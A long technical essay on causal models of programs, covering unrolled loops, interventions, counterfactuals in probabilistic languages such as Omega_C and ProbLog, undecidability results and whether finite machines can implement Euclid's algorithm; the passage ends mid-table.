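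Unrolling and latching work for programs in general. In their later work on computation, Gladyshev and colleagues give equations for an arbitrary Turing machine, with one variable for the machine's internal state and one for each square of the tape. They number the squares from the machine's current position, so X_0 is always the square it is reading. If the machine writes a symbol and moves right, X_(−1) takes that symbol and every other square variable takes the value of its neighbour on the right. Once the machine reaches a final state, all the variables keep their values.

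They prove that these equations accept the same inputs as the machine. If each variable has a copy for every step, the equations are computable and the step number can serve as the time, so the model meets Ibeling and Icard's definition. Some interventions are awkward because the numbering shifts with each move. X_3 then refers to a different square, so holding one square fixed requires intervening on a different variable after each move.

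### Holding tape squares in an implementation claim

Geiger, Harding and Icard's account of implementation relies on the correspondence between programs and causal models. They say that for a Turing machine, the variables can be the squares of the tape, and an intervention holds squares at chosen values and prevents them from being rewritten. Icard's original proposal uses the same arrangement, and composition can fail in it. Yet their account requires the program's model to be a constructive abstraction of the physical system's model, and a model that violates composition cannot be a constructive abstraction of one that satisfies it.

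Euclid's algorithm shows why. Let the low-level model be the unrolled loop, and let the high-level model have a single variable b, matched to the group of all the B_t. The ordinary run on (48, 18) ends with b = 0, so the map for this group has to translate the sequence 18, 12, 6, 0, 0, ... into 0. To represent holding b at 0 throughout, the map also has to translate 0, 0, 0, ... into 0. On the same input, fixing the group to the first sequence changes nothing, so a ends at 6, but fixing it to the second makes a end at 48. Both interventions translate into "hold b at 0", so the high-level model would need two different outcomes for the same intervention.

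A plain exact transformation can avoid the conflict because its map on interventions need not cover every low-level intervention. The map can omit the first sequence and include only those that hold b constant. But a constructive abstraction must translate every setting of a group for which the group's map is defined, and that map must be defined for the first sequence for the ordinary run to have a translation.

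Geiger, Harding and Icard assume acyclic models for simplicity, but mention in a footnote that it sometimes makes sense to "unravel" a cyclic system through time. Under their account, this step seems necessary for a program that reuses its variables in a loop whenever composition fails. The high-level model then has a separate variable for each pass, so the values 18, 12, 6 and 0 belong to B_0, B_1, B_2 and B_3.

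## What happens when random choices decide how long the loop runs?

Euclid's algorithm makes the same number of passes every time it runs on a given input. If a program makes random choices, two runs on the same input can differ in length. Structural causal models handle chance by moving it into background variables that nothing in the model affects, which keeps the equations deterministic. Icard does the same with a program's random choices.

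### A tape of random bits

Icard's probabilistic machine can read from an extra, infinite tape of random bits. Each bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Once we fix the contents of this tape, the machine behaves like an ordinary deterministic program. An intervention blocks writes to the program's variables, as before, but does not change the random tape.

A particular string of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The probability that the machine halts with output y is therefore

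P(y) = the sum of 2^(−length of r) over all bit strings r

where r ranges over the strings that the machine reads exactly to the end before halting with output y.

For example, a version of Euclid's algorithm could read one random bit and start from (48, 18) if the bit is 0 and from (21, 13) if it is 1. It then returns 6 or 1, each with probability 1/2. If we hold b at 5 throughout, no run halts and every output has probability 0. In general, the output probabilities form a semi-measure, which means they add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability of never halting.

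A program halts almost surely if its outputs have a total probability of 1. It may still have runs that never end, as long as their total probability is 0. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) gives the example of a program that reads random bits until it finds a 1. It would read forever if every bit were 0, but the probability of that is 0.

*Beyond Almost-Sure Termination* (Icard, 2017) proves that probabilistic machines define exactly the enumerable semi-measures. A semi-measure is enumerable if an algorithm can produce lower bounds on each output's probability that converge to the true value. Every machine's semi-measure is enumerable because one can run the machine on more and more bit strings, for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of the strings on which it has halted with a given output.

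Conversely, one can build a machine from the lower bounds. Whenever the lower bound for an output rises, the machine assigns that output a new piece of the line from 0 to 1, whose length equals the rise. The pieces fit because the probabilities add up to at most 1. The machine reads its random bits as the binary digits of a point on the line, and halts with output y as soon as the digits show that the point lies in a piece assigned to y. If the point lies in no piece, the machine runs forever.

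Upper bounds are harder, because a run that has not halted yet may still do so. If the program halts almost surely, subtracting the lower bounds for all other outputs from 1 gives an upper bound.

### The tortoise and the hare

Icard's main example of a random loop is a race:

```
t := 0;  T_0 := 1;  H_0 := 0
while H_t < T_t:
    T_(t+1) := T_t + 1;  H_(t+1) := H_t
    with probability 1/4:  H_(t+1) := H_t + (random number from 1 to 7)
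    t := t + 1
```

T_t and H_t are the positions of the tortoise and the hare at time t. The tortoise moves one place at each step. The hare jumps about once every four steps, by four places on average, so its average speed is also one place per step. The tortoise's lead therefore has no tendency to grow or shrink. A random walk of this kind reaches zero with probability 1, so the program halts almost surely.

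Its average running time is nevertheless infinite. If it were finite, the tortoise's average lead at the end would equal its lead at the start, which is impossible because the hare has caught up by then. In Icard's simulations with a head start of five places, about three quarters of the runs ended within 100 steps. The average length was still in the tens of thousands of steps, even though the simulations stopped any run that reached ten million.

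If the tortoise moves slightly faster, its lead grows on average, and there is some chance that the hare never catches up. Icard argues that theories of the mind should not allow the first program and exclude the second, since in practice they behave almost the same. One might object that a person who cuts off long simulations is really running a program that always halts. Icard replies that the same reasoning would also remove the reason for using unbounded loops. We understand a while-loop as a procedure that could run for any length of time, even though no actual computer can.

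The chance that H_2 ≥ T_2 depends on where the hare is at time 1, when the tortoise is at 2:

| H_1 | Probability | Chance that H_2 ≥ T_2 from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 5/28, a jump of at least 3 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 1/28 | 6/28, a jump of at least 2 | 0.008 |
| 2 to 7 | 6/28 | 1, the race is over | 0.214 |

The products add up to about 0.36. In the last row, the loop stops at time 1, so the program never writes H_2 or T_2. Both keep their default value of 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. Latching would give the same total, because it would copy H_1 and T_1 forward. If the race went on instead, a hare at 2 would need another jump to reach the tortoise at 3, and the total would be about 0.33.

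Setting H_1 to 1 leaves only the middle row, so the chance falls to 6/28, or about 0.21. Observing that H_1 is 1 gives the same figure, because the hare's earlier choices affect the rest of the race only through H_1.

The loop's stopping condition also affects the causal graph. Icard draws the graph of this program as two separate chains, one for the tortoise and one for the hare. But by Icard's own definition of direct cause, H_0 is a direct cause of T_1, because the hare's position helps determine whether the loop makes another pass. Suppose we hold T_0 at 1, H_1 at 10 and all later variables at 0. If H_0 is 0, the loop makes one pass and sets T_1 to 2. If H_0 is 5, the loop never starts and T_1 stays at 0.

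### If the hare had not jumped

Suppose we observe this race:

| Time | Tortoise | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Would the hare have caught up by time 4 if it had not jumped at time 1? Icard answers with a three-step procedure that Judea Pearl developed for structural causal models:

1. Condition on the observations. This keeps only the random tapes on which the hare jumps by 1 at time 1, stays put at time 2 and jumps by 3 at time 3.
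2. Intervene by holding H_1 at 0.
3. Rerun the program on the remaining tapes. The hare is now at 0 at time 2 and at 3 at time 3. The tortoise is at 4, so the race goes on.

At time 4 the tortoise is at 5, so the hare needs a jump of at least 2. The chance of this is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

The actual race ended at time 3, so the observations don't show whether the hare would have jumped at time 4. The counterfactual run needs a random choice that the actual run never made. We can be certain that the hare would not have caught up at time 3, because that part of the run needs no new choice.

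For the first step, Icard assumes that the program checking the observations halts almost surely and has a positive chance of confirming them. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2015) lists loops and nonterminating runs among the reasons conditioning is "far from trivial".

### Which random choices do the two runs share?

Holding H_1 at 0 did not change which random numbers the program drew at time 1. The program still selected a jump and drew a length of 1, but it could not store the result. Suppose instead that a variable J_t records whether the hare jumps at time t, and that the program draws a length only if J_t is 1. If we express "the hare had not jumped" as J_1 := 0, the program skips one draw. The later steps could then reuse the draws of the actual run in at least three ways.

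- **By time.** Every decision and every length belongs to a particular time. The hare again jumps by 3 at time 3, and the chance of catching up by time 4 is 3/14, as before.
- **By order of jumps.** The lengths belong to the hare's first jump, its second jump, and so on. The jump at time 3 is now the first one, so it has length 1 and takes the hare to 1. A jump at time 4 would be the second, with length 3, and would take the hare only to 4. The chance is 0.
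- **By position on the tape.** The program reads whatever bits come next. Suppose it jumps if the next two bits are both 1, and reads the length as a three-bit binary number, trying again if it gets 000. If neither length needed a second try, the tape for the observed race begins 11 001 xy 11 011, where xy is 00, 01 or 10. With J_1 at 0, the program divides the same bits into different groups. If xy is 01, it reads 11 00 10 11 101, so the hare jumps by 5 at time 4 and catches up. In the other two cases it doesn't, so the chance is 1/3.

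All three versions give the same probabilities for ordinary races and for new races in which someone prevents the first jump, so no experiment on separate races could tell them apart. A similar problem arises in ProbLog, a language that combines logical rules with facts that hold with a given probability. *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?* (2023) presents two ProbLog programs that have the same distribution but give different answers to a counterfactual question. An algorithm that learns programs from samples cannot distinguish them.

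The right way to match random numbers depends on what they represent. Matching by time makes sense if a jump's length depends on the wind at that moment, while matching by order is better if the hare tires with each jump in a way that was settled before the race. Matching by tape position is hard to defend, because it turns bits that stood for a length into bits that stand for a decision. It also causes a problem when an intervention shortens the loop. Suppose the program tosses a coin after the race to decide whether it rains that evening. Setting H_1 to 2 ends the race at time 1, so the coin toss would use the bits that had decided the hare's next move, and the intervention could change whether it rains.

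A programmer can make each draw keep its own bits, even when the program skips or adds other draws, by dividing the endless tape of random bits into infinitely many endless tapes, one for each possible draw. But the programmer still has to decide what counts as the same draw.

Random choices also decide how long a language model runs, since it usually picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it picks the one that marks the end. *Gumbel counterfactual generation from language models* turns this kind of model into structural equations by separating the scores for possible next tokens from the random noise used to choose among them. One can then change the model while keeping the noise the same. The paper notes that more than one choice of noise is possible and that the infinite number of possible texts needs special care.

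### Programs with unknown objects

BLOG, the language behind the radar example, identifies random quantities by the objects they describe, such as the position of the k-th aircraft. Ibeling and Icard include BLOG programs in the class they match with computable structural causal models. They add chance to the equations by making some variables background variables and giving them a probability distribution.

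If each aircraft has its own background variables, the sharing works well for the question about five more aircraft. The existing aircraft stay where they are and the new ones get random positions. It works less well for removing a particular aircraft, because lowering the number from 20 to 19 removes aircraft 20, whichever one that happens to be.

BLOG allows an unlimited number of objects, so it can represent an unbounded loop with new variables for every step. The race as written is outside Ibeling and Icard's class because it stops writing positions once the hare catches up. A latched version, which would keep repeating the final positions, would be in the class.

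### Languages with a built-in intervention

In *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) introduce Omega_C, a probabilistic language with an operator for interventions. They compare causal graphs to programs without branches or loops, which cannot express models with an unknown number of variables. Omega_C can express any computable simulation, including those with unbounded recursion.

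Every random variable in Omega_C is a function of ω, which contains all the program's randomness. A counterfactual evaluates the original program and the changed program at the same ω. In one example, a player chooses a number, and the program then draws ω from 0 to 6. The player wins if the two numbers differ by at most 1. Suppose the player chose 1 and lost, so ω must be 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the player had chosen 4, they would have won with three of these four values, so the counterfactual chance of winning is 3/4.

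A program with many draws needs a separate part of ω for each. In the earlier language Omega, described in *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019), a unique identifier links each draw to its part. Tavares and colleagues recognise that an intervention can change the path a program takes, so that the two runs use different variables. They therefore tie a variable's identity to the structure of the program. In a loop, the identity also has to depend on the pass, because the same line of code makes a new draw each time. For the race, this would mean matching by time.

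Omega_C stores each variable's definition and computes its value only when needed, so the intervention operator can replace a definition and recompute everything that depends on it. Tavares and colleagues prove that no purely local rewriting of the code could add this operator to the language.

But the operator can only change variables that are visible from outside, and the values inside a recursive function usually are not. Tavares and colleagues had this problem with a model of blood glucose, in which a recursive function advances the patient's state in small time steps. They added a function τ that normally returns the state unchanged. Replacing τ with a function that increases food intake at one chosen time then intervenes on a single step.

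The same method works for Euclid's algorithm:

gcd(a, b, t) = a if τ(b, t) = 0, and gcd(τ(b, t), a mod τ(b, t), t + 1) otherwise

If τ(b, t) is always b, then gcd(48, 18, 0) is 6. If we replace τ with a function that returns 7 at t = 1 and b at all other times, the result is 1. The infinite model gives the same result for B_1 := 7, but only a programmer who expected the question would have included τ.

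Pyro and Venture, two other probabilistic languages, also allow unbounded loops and let users force a variable to a chosen value. According to Tavares and colleagues, users compute counterfactuals in these languages by drawing samples that fit the observations, changing the model, and running the changed model on those samples. In Pyro, the programmer names every draw, and a name inside a loop normally includes the step number. The programmer therefore decides what the two runs share. ChiRho, a library that adds interventions and counterfactuals to Pyro, relies on the same names.

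*MultiVerse* (2019) criticises existing methods for requiring users to modify their models and maintain several versions. Its system automates the three steps and uses importance sampling, which weights random runs by how well they fit the observations. Tavares and colleagues object that systems of this kind make it hard to combine interventions and observations freely, for example when someone observes the result of an intervention but does not know when the intervention took place.

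*Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019) allows an intervention to be any edit to a program's code. It leaves open whether this approach could handle counterfactuals. Since an edit can add or delete random draws anywhere, one would first have to specify which draws carry over to the edited program.

### Counterfactuals in ProbLog

In ProbLog, all randomness comes from named facts with probabilities, and the rules are deterministic. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (*"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, 2023) answer counterfactual questions by making two copies of the rules, one for the actual situation and one for the counterfactual, that share the same random facts. They then condition on observations in the actual copy and intervene on the counterfactual copy.

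In their example, it is spring or summer with probability 0.5. In those seasons, a sprinkler is on with probability 0.7 and it rains with probability 0.1. In the other seasons, the sprinkler is off and it rains with probability 0.6. The road is slippery if the sprinkler is on or it rains. Suppose someone sees that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. It must then be spring or summer, because the sprinkler is off in the other seasons. If the sprinkler were off instead, the road would be slippery only if it rained, which has probability 0.1.

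Sharing facts by name is simple because the list of names is finite. ProbLog has recursive rules, but Kiesel and colleagues prove their method correct only for finite programs with exactly one solution under every intervention. The race would therefore need a time limit, with separate random facts for each time up to that limit. A program that covered only the three steps of the observed race could not answer the question about time 4.

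Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, avoid the second copy by removing the rules for the variable they intervene on and putting its new value into the rules that use it. In their tests, this took about 35% less time than using two copies. Their method also requires a unique solution.

The single-copy procedure has a more serious problem for loops. As printed, it conditions on the observations inside the changed program, which is correct only if the intervention cannot affect what was observed. Suppose we observe only that the road is slippery and ask whether it would be slippery with the sprinkler off. The two-copy method gives 10/19, or about 0.53, which is the probability of rain given that the road is slippery. The single-copy procedure gives 1, because it uses the same variable for the observation and the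 question. In counterfactuals about loops, the intervention often affects what was observed. In the race, for example, the intervention at time 1 affects the positions we observed at times 2 and 3.

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) extends interventions in ProbLog to programs with cycles. In its example, two people are drinking tea when the doorbell rings, and each will answer the door if the other does not. The method gives each of the two outcomes a probability of one half. Like the cyclic equations for Icard's neighbours, the rules do not specify who acts first. Rückschloß and Weitkämper assume that all events happen at the same time and allow only finite probability spaces, so their extension does not cover loops with an unlimited number of passes.

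### A logic for random programs

Ibeling gives a logic for reasoning about all probabilistic simulation models, including those that may never halt. Its basic claims have the form "if we held these variables at these values, the program would halt with this result", and one can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". A combined claim is true or false on any fixed random tape, and its probability is the chance of getting a tape that makes it true.

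All the parts of a combined claim refer to the same tape, so one claim can describe both the actual run and a counterfactual run. The two runs therefore share their random bits by position, unless the programmer has reserved separate bits for each draw.

The logic also contains linear inequalities between probabilities. Let E be the claim that the program produces the observed race, and C the claim that the hare would have caught up by time 4 if H_1 had been 0. The result of the three-step procedure is then

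14 × P(E and C) = 3 × P(E)

which one can write as two inequalities. (Variables in this logic are single bits, so each position in the race would need several.)

The axioms combine the usual rules for probabilities and inequalities with Ibeling and Icard's earlier logic for deterministic programs. Ibeling proves that they are complete for all probabilistic simulation models. A second version is complete for programs that halt almost surely under every intervention. Deciding whether some program satisfies a given formula is NP-complete, as is satisfiability in propositional logic.

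To prove completeness, Ibeling constructs, for any consistent formula, a program that draws one random number and uses it to choose among a finite list of deterministic programs. For the version about halting programs, every program on the list runs for a bounded time. If the race with the hare halts almost surely under every intervention, any formula true of it is therefore also true of some program that makes one random draw and then stops within a fixed number of steps. The logic can describe what a random loop does under particular interventions, but it cannot express that the loop has no upper limit on its number of steps.

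## What do the models say about a run that never halts, and can it be checked?

If Euclid's algorithm starts on (48, 18) with b held at 7 for the whole run, the loop never ends, as with b held at 5 in the earlier examples. The first pass computes 48 mod 7 = 6 and moves 7 into a, but the write to b has no effect. The second pass computes 7 mod 7 = 0 and leaves a and b at 7, and every later pass does the same.

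### One endless run in each kind of model

The models introduced so far represent this run in different ways:

| Model | Result with b held at 7 | Sign that the run never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation model | no final values | every "would" claim is true, every "might" claim is false |
| Infinite unrolled model | A_t = 7 from step 1 on, B_t = 7 throughout | every flag H_t is 0 |
| Latched cyclic equations | a = 7, b = 7 | b is not 0 |
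| GSEM with an empty set | no outcome | the set is empty |
| GSEM with an error value | all the steps, and G = "none" | the value of G |
| Probabilistic program | every output has probability 0 | the missing probability is 1 |

The first row follows the definitions in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, where "if b were held at 7, a would end at 6" is true if every halting run under that intervention ends with a = 6. The "might" version is true if at least one halting run does. With b held at 7 there are no halting runs, so it is true that a would end at 6, that it would end at 99, and that it would end at both. This is odd, but it lets the logic express non-halting, because a program never halts under an intervention exactly when it is true that a contradiction would result.

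Icard earlier used a stricter reading, on which a "would" claim is true only if the program halts and the claimed result holds. If the program never halts, "a would end at 6" and "a would not end at 6" are both false. For a program without choices, this strict "would" is the same as the later "might".

The looser reading, which computer scientists call partial correctness, suits someone who wants to know that a program never returns a wrong answer and will check separately that it halts. Someone who depends on getting an answer needs the stricter one, because on the looser reading a program that never halts satisfies every specification.

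A programmer who wants to know what is in a frozen program's memory can use the infinite model, which gives A_1000 = 7. Neither reading helps with this. The infinite model is also the natural choice for programs that should never halt, such as operating systems, which have no final values.

A GSEM should use an error value for an endless run if the question is what caused the answer. Peters and Halpern count something as an actual cause only if some intervention leads to at least one outcome in which the effect is absent. Suppose we ask whether b's value was a cause of the answer 6, and the proposed intervention, holding b at 7, makes the program run forever. If an endless run has no outcome, the intervention doesn't count because it leads to no outcome in which the answer 6 is absent. If the model gives the endless run the error value G = "none", there is such an outcome, and the intervention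 counts.

The empty set also conflicts with acyclicity. Suppose we hold every B_t at 7 except B_5. If we set B_5 to 0, the program halts at step 5 and the model has an outcome, in which A_1 = 7. If we set B_5 to 7, the program never halts and the model has no outcome, so A_1 has no value. The change at step 5 has removed a value at step 1, which an acyclic model does not allow. Peters and Halpern met a similar problem with differential equations that have no solution beyond some time. They suggest keeping the values up to that time and assigning "error" to all later ones, which restores a form of acyclicity. In Euclid's algorithm, every variable at a finite step has a value, so only G needs the special value.

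In a probabilistic program, some runs may halt and others not. Suppose a faulty memory cell keeps b stuck at 7 with probability 1/4 and otherwise works normally. On (48, 18) the program returns 6 with probability 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that it never halts. Dividing by 3/4 gives the distribution among finished runs, in which 6 is certain. This distribution is right for someone who sees only finished runs, but someone deciding how long to wait also needs to know the probability that the run never halts.

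Ibeling's logic of random programs can express both figures. The statement "a might end at 6" has probability 3/4 because it is true only on random tapes where the program halts, while "a would end at 6" has probability 1 because it is also vacuously true on tapes where the program never halts. The difference between these probabilities is always the chance of never halting.

### The axioms for determinism and halting

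*On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* starts from a few principles that hold for all programs. For example, if someone holds b at 7, then b would end at 7, and whatever follows logically from a result that would occur would occur too. Two optional axioms relate "would" and "might":

- F: if a result might occur, it would occur.
- D: if a result would occur, it might occur.

F corresponds to determinism. A deterministic program has at most one halting run, so whatever is true of one halting run is true of all of them. A nondeterministic program that can start from either (48, 18) or (21, 13) violates F, because a could end at 6 or at 1.

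D corresponds to halting under every intervention, because if at least one run halts, anything true of all halting runs is true of some. Euclid's algorithm satisfies F but not D. With b held at 7, it never halts, so it is vacuously true that a would end at 99 but false that a might end at 99.

The paper proves that the basic principles are complete for the class of all programs. Adding one of these axioms gives a complete system for deterministic programs, adding the other gives one for programs that always halt, and adding both gives one for programs that are deterministic and always halt. For programs with choices, however, D requires only that some run halts. Suppose a program chooses between running Euclid's algorithm normally and looping forever. It satisfies D as long as the first branch halts, and no formula of the logic can reveal the second branch, because both "would" and "might"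 refer only to halting runs.

Halpern and Peters's axioms for GSEMs include the same two conditions, "at most one outcome" and "at least one outcome". A GSEM that returns the empty set for endless runs of Euclid's algorithm satisfies the first but not the second.

Ibeling and Icard combine F and D into one axiom for computable structural causal models, where every intervention has exactly one solution. Under this axiom, "the result would not occur" is true exactly when "the result would occur" is false. They add that if models may "crash" and have no solution, only one direction of this equivalence survives. Which direction survives depends on how "would" claims are read after a crash. Ibeling and Icard count a "would" claim as true only if there is a solution, so after a crash "a would end at 6" and "a would not end at 6" are both false, and the second no longer follows from the falsity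 of the first. On the looser reading both are true, so the falsity of the first no longer follows from the second. Anyone who moves a proof about endless runs from one paper to the other has to check which direction it uses.

### What no algorithm can decide

For Euclid's algorithm, we can work out exactly which held-throughout interventions prevent halting. Look at b once the intervention has stored its values. If b is 0, the loop never starts. If b is not 0, there are three cases:

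- If someone holds b, the loop never ends.
- If someone holds r at a number other than 0, every pass copies that number into b, so the loop never ends. (If they hold r at 0, it ends after one pass.)
- If nobody holds b or r, the remainder is smaller on every pass and the loop ends, even if someone holds a.

*On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given result might occur under a given intervention, provided the result does not contradict the intervention. The paper derives this from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. It can also be shown directly by building, from any program P, a new program that runs P in a part of memory the intervention doesn't touch, then writes the result in question and halts. The result might occur exactly if P halts, so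 an algorithm for deciding such claims would solve the halting problem.

Computable structural causal models avoid this difficulty for claims about particular steps. One can find out whether A_1000 would be 7 by computing the variables in order until A_1000 has a value, which always happens. The difficulty remains for claims about all steps, such as "every flag H_t is 0".

The problem of checking also arises for claims about all interventions. Whether X is a direct cause of Y depends on pairs of interventions that differ only in X. Icard proves that this question is semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every direct cause but may search forever when there is none.

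The search goes through all pairs of such interventions. An algorithm can list them because each intervention sets only finitely many variables to anything other than 0. Because a run may never halt, the algorithm alternates between pairs instead of waiting for one to finish, running each for more and more steps. If X is a direct cause of Y, the two runs in some pair eventually halt with different values of Y.

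Icard shows that no algorithm can also detect every case where the relation fails. He takes an arbitrary program P and builds another that runs P on the number in X_1 and writes P's output to X_2. X_1 is then a direct cause of X_2 exactly when P gives different outputs for some pair of inputs, and no algorithm can decide this for every P. Euclid's loop has no arrows under Icard's definition, but we know that from reasoning about the loop. The search would run forever without reporting anything.

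The search eventually lists every arrow, so the causal graph of any program is computably enumerable, meaning that some algorithm can list its arrows. Icard also proves the converse, that every such graph is the causal graph of some program. It follows that the graph of a single program can be undecidable. Suppose we number all programs and draw an arrow from X_(2n) to X_(2n+1) if and only if program n halts. An algorithm can list these arrows by running all the programs in parallel, so some program has this graph, but no algorithm can tell which arrows are missing.

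Cyclic equations have a similar limit. To prove that no algorithm can compute their equilibria in general, Brulé builds a network of variables that imitates a Turing machine step by step. The machine's tape becomes two stacks, lists of bits that one can read and change only at the top. A single number q stores a whole stack, by adding up the following terms for the bits w_1, w_2, w_3 and so on, starting from the top:

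q = (2w_1 + 1)/4 + (2w_2 + 1)/16 + (2w_3 + 1)/64 + ...

The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The top bit can be read with a threshold, because q is at least 3/4 if the bit is 1 and below 1/2 if it is 0. Computing 4q − 3 removes a 1 from the top and here gives 1/4, the number for a stack with a single 0. Adding a bit takes similar arithmetic. Simple rules relating a fixed number of variables at neighbouring time steps can therefore carry out any computation, and an algorithm that found the equilibrium of every such network would solve the halting problem.

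The construction needs variables that store numbers with unlimited precision. Brulé shows that a fixed number of variables with finitely many values each cannot simulate a Turing machine, because they cannot store an unbounded tape. Any random noise in q eventually corrupts the stack, so the result applies to idealised equations and is less informative about physical networks. The cyclic equations for Euclid's algorithm have only two variables, but both range over all whole numbers, so Brulé's result about finite variables does not cover them.

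Brulé sums up the consequence for causal inference as "Nonparametric, cyclic, complete: pick at most two". A method that allows cycles and assumes nothing about the form of the equations cannot guarantee an answer to every question that has one. If it has not answered, the user may be unable to tell whether the question has no answer or the method needs more time.

### Why consistency is easier to decide

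Deciding whether some claims are true of at least one program is much easier than deciding whether they are true of a given program. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* proves that the easier problem is NP-complete. One can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

This may seem surprising, since checking a claim against even one program is undecidable. But if any program satisfies a finite set of claims, a very simple one does too. Consider three claims about the input (48, 18): without intervention, a ends at 6; with b held at 0, a ends at 48; and with b held at 7, the program never halts. The following program satisfies all three:

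```
if b is held at 7:       loop forever
else if b is held at 0:  a := 48
else:                    a := 6
```

The program tests whether an intervention is holding b fixed by trying to change b, as an earlier section described. It has one branch for each intervention that the claims mention, and each branch either writes the required values or enters an obvious endless loop, so a reader can tell what the program does without running it. The length of such a program grows at most with the cube of the length of the claims, so an algorithm can guess one and check it quickly.

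Any finite list of claims about interventions that is true of Euclid's algorithm is also true of a program that only looks up which intervention someone has made. This simpler program contains no division or remainders. It also uses a fixed amount of memory, so, according to the paper, the same axioms are complete for machines with finitely many states.

An infinite list of causal claims can be true of no program even if every finite part of it is true of some program. Let f be a function that no algorithm can compute, with f(n) never equal to n. Suppose all variables start at 0, and for each n consider the claim that setting X_n to 1 would also turn X_(f(n)) to 1 and leave every other variable at 0. Any finite number of these claims is true of some program, which can store the required values in a table. No program satisfies all of them, since one could then compute f(n) by setting X_n to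 1 and looking for the other variable that changed.

### What a finite test can refute

Suppose someone builds a device and claims that it runs Euclid's algorithm. An experimenter can enter any two numbers, read a, b and a halting flag after each pass, and change a or b at chosen steps. We can assume the readings are free of error. The experimenter can run only finitely many tests, each lasting finitely many passes.

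| Claim about the device | Can finite tests confirm it? | Can finite tests refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| It halts on (48, 18) | yes | no |
| It never halts with b held at 7 | no | yes |
| It agrees with the infinite model at every finite step | no | yes |
| It halts on every input | no | no |

The claim that a device agrees with the model covers every input, every finite list of single-step interventions and every step, so one mismatch refutes it. For example, on (48, 18) with b set to 7 after the first pass, the model has (7, 4) after the second pass, so a device that shows (7, 5) does not agree with it. But no number of successful tests confirms the claim, because the device could still differ from the model on an untested input or at a later pass.

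The claim that the device halts on every input means that, for every input, the flag is 1 at some step. Confirming it would require testing infinitely many inputs. Refuting it would require an input on which the device never halts, and no finite test can establish that, because a device that has run for a million passes may halt on the next one.

In the logic of simulation models, one halting run with the right result confirms a "might" claim, but no amount of waiting refutes it. One halting run with the wrong result refutes a "would" claim. Two runs from the same state with different final results refute determinism, one of the logic's two optional axioms. No finite set of runs refutes the other axiom, that the device halts under every intervention.

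Agreement with the model is the stronger of the last two claims in the table, because Euclid's algorithm halts on every input and a device that agrees with it at every step must halt too. Yet a test can refute only the stronger claim, because that claim sets a deadline for each input. On (48, 18) the model has H_3 = 1, so a device that starts a fourth pass has already failed. For inputs below 100 with a ≥ b, a tenth pass refutes agreement. A test of whether a device halts properly should therefore compare it with the program, or at least with a stated time limit.

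With b held at 7, a finite observation can establish that the device never halts only under assumptions about how the device works inside. The values of a, b and r are 7, 7 and 0 after both the second and third passes. If the device is deterministic and these three numbers are its entire state, it must repeat this pass for as long as someone holds b at 7. But if it also contains a counter that switches it off after a million passes, the three numbers repeat in the same way until it stops.

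## Can the steps of an unbounded loop be matched to the parts of a finite machine?

Geiger, Harding and Icard count a computer as running a program only if the program's causal model is a constructive abstraction of the computer's. The natural causal model of Euclid's algorithm unrolls the loop infinitely, with variables A_t, B_t and H_t for every step t. A real computer has finitely many parts, each with finitely many states, and it takes longer on some passes through the loop than on others. Each of these facts is enough to prevent a match. The arguments below for this claim are inferences from the definition of constructive abstraction, not findings of Geiger and his co-authors.

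### Too few values

Geiger and colleagues require an alignment to give each high-level variable a non-empty group of low-level variables, and a map from that group's values that reaches every value of the high-level variable.

A computer might store a and b in two 64-bit registers and a halting flag in one more bit. A low-level model with one variable per bit then has 129 variables. Each step of the loop needs at least three variables of its own, so the model has enough for at most 43 steps.

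Adding time to the low-level model removes this shortage of variables. If each bit has a separate variable for each tick of the computer's clock, and the computer can run forever, there are infinitely many variables. But A_0 alone ranges over all whole numbers, and no finite group of bits has enough joint values to match them. A group of 64 bits has 2^64 joint values, and a thousand bits followed over a thousand ticks have 2^1,000,000.

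An infinite group would have enough values. Someone could enter b one digit per tick, for as many ticks as it takes, and match B_0 with the input line at all those ticks. But the computer then has to store b while it waits for a. If the computer has K states, then among more than K values of b with the same number of digits, two must leave it in the same state. It will then compute the same remainder for both, whatever a follows. When a equals the smaller of the two values, that remainder must be wrong for at least one of them, because dividing a by the smaller value leaves 0 and dividing it by the larger leaves a.

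This problem does not arise in some recent work on abstraction, which allows only finitely many values per variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026), which brings several kinds of causal abstraction into one framework, makes this restriction, as does *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025). The second paper relaxes the usual rule that two low-level settings with the same translation must have the same effects, by treating a high-level setting as a random mixture of low-level ones. This helps when the low level has more detail than the high level can keep, but a finite computer has too few states to represent every step of an unbounded loop. The bubble sort example of Geiger and colleagues does have infinitely many values, but at both levels.

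### A remainder that arrives at different times

Many simple machines compute a mod b by repeated subtraction. Suppose a machine has two registers, x and y, which initially hold a and b. On each tick it subtracts y from x if x is at least y, and otherwise swaps their values. It stops when y is 0. Each swap completes one pass through Euclid's loop.

| Tick | (x, y) for input (48, 18) | (x, y) for input (192, 18) |
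|---|---|---|
| 0 | (48, 18) | (192, 18) |
| 2 | (12, 18) | (156, 18) |
| 3 | (18, 12), first pass done | (138, 18) |
| 5 | (12, 6), second pass done | (102, 18) |
| 8 | (6, 0), third pass done | (48, 18) |
| 10 | (6, 0) | (12, 18) |
| 11 | (6, 0) | (18, 12), first pass done |
| 13 | (6, 0) | (12, 6), second pass done |
| 16 | (6, 0) | (6, 0), third pass done |

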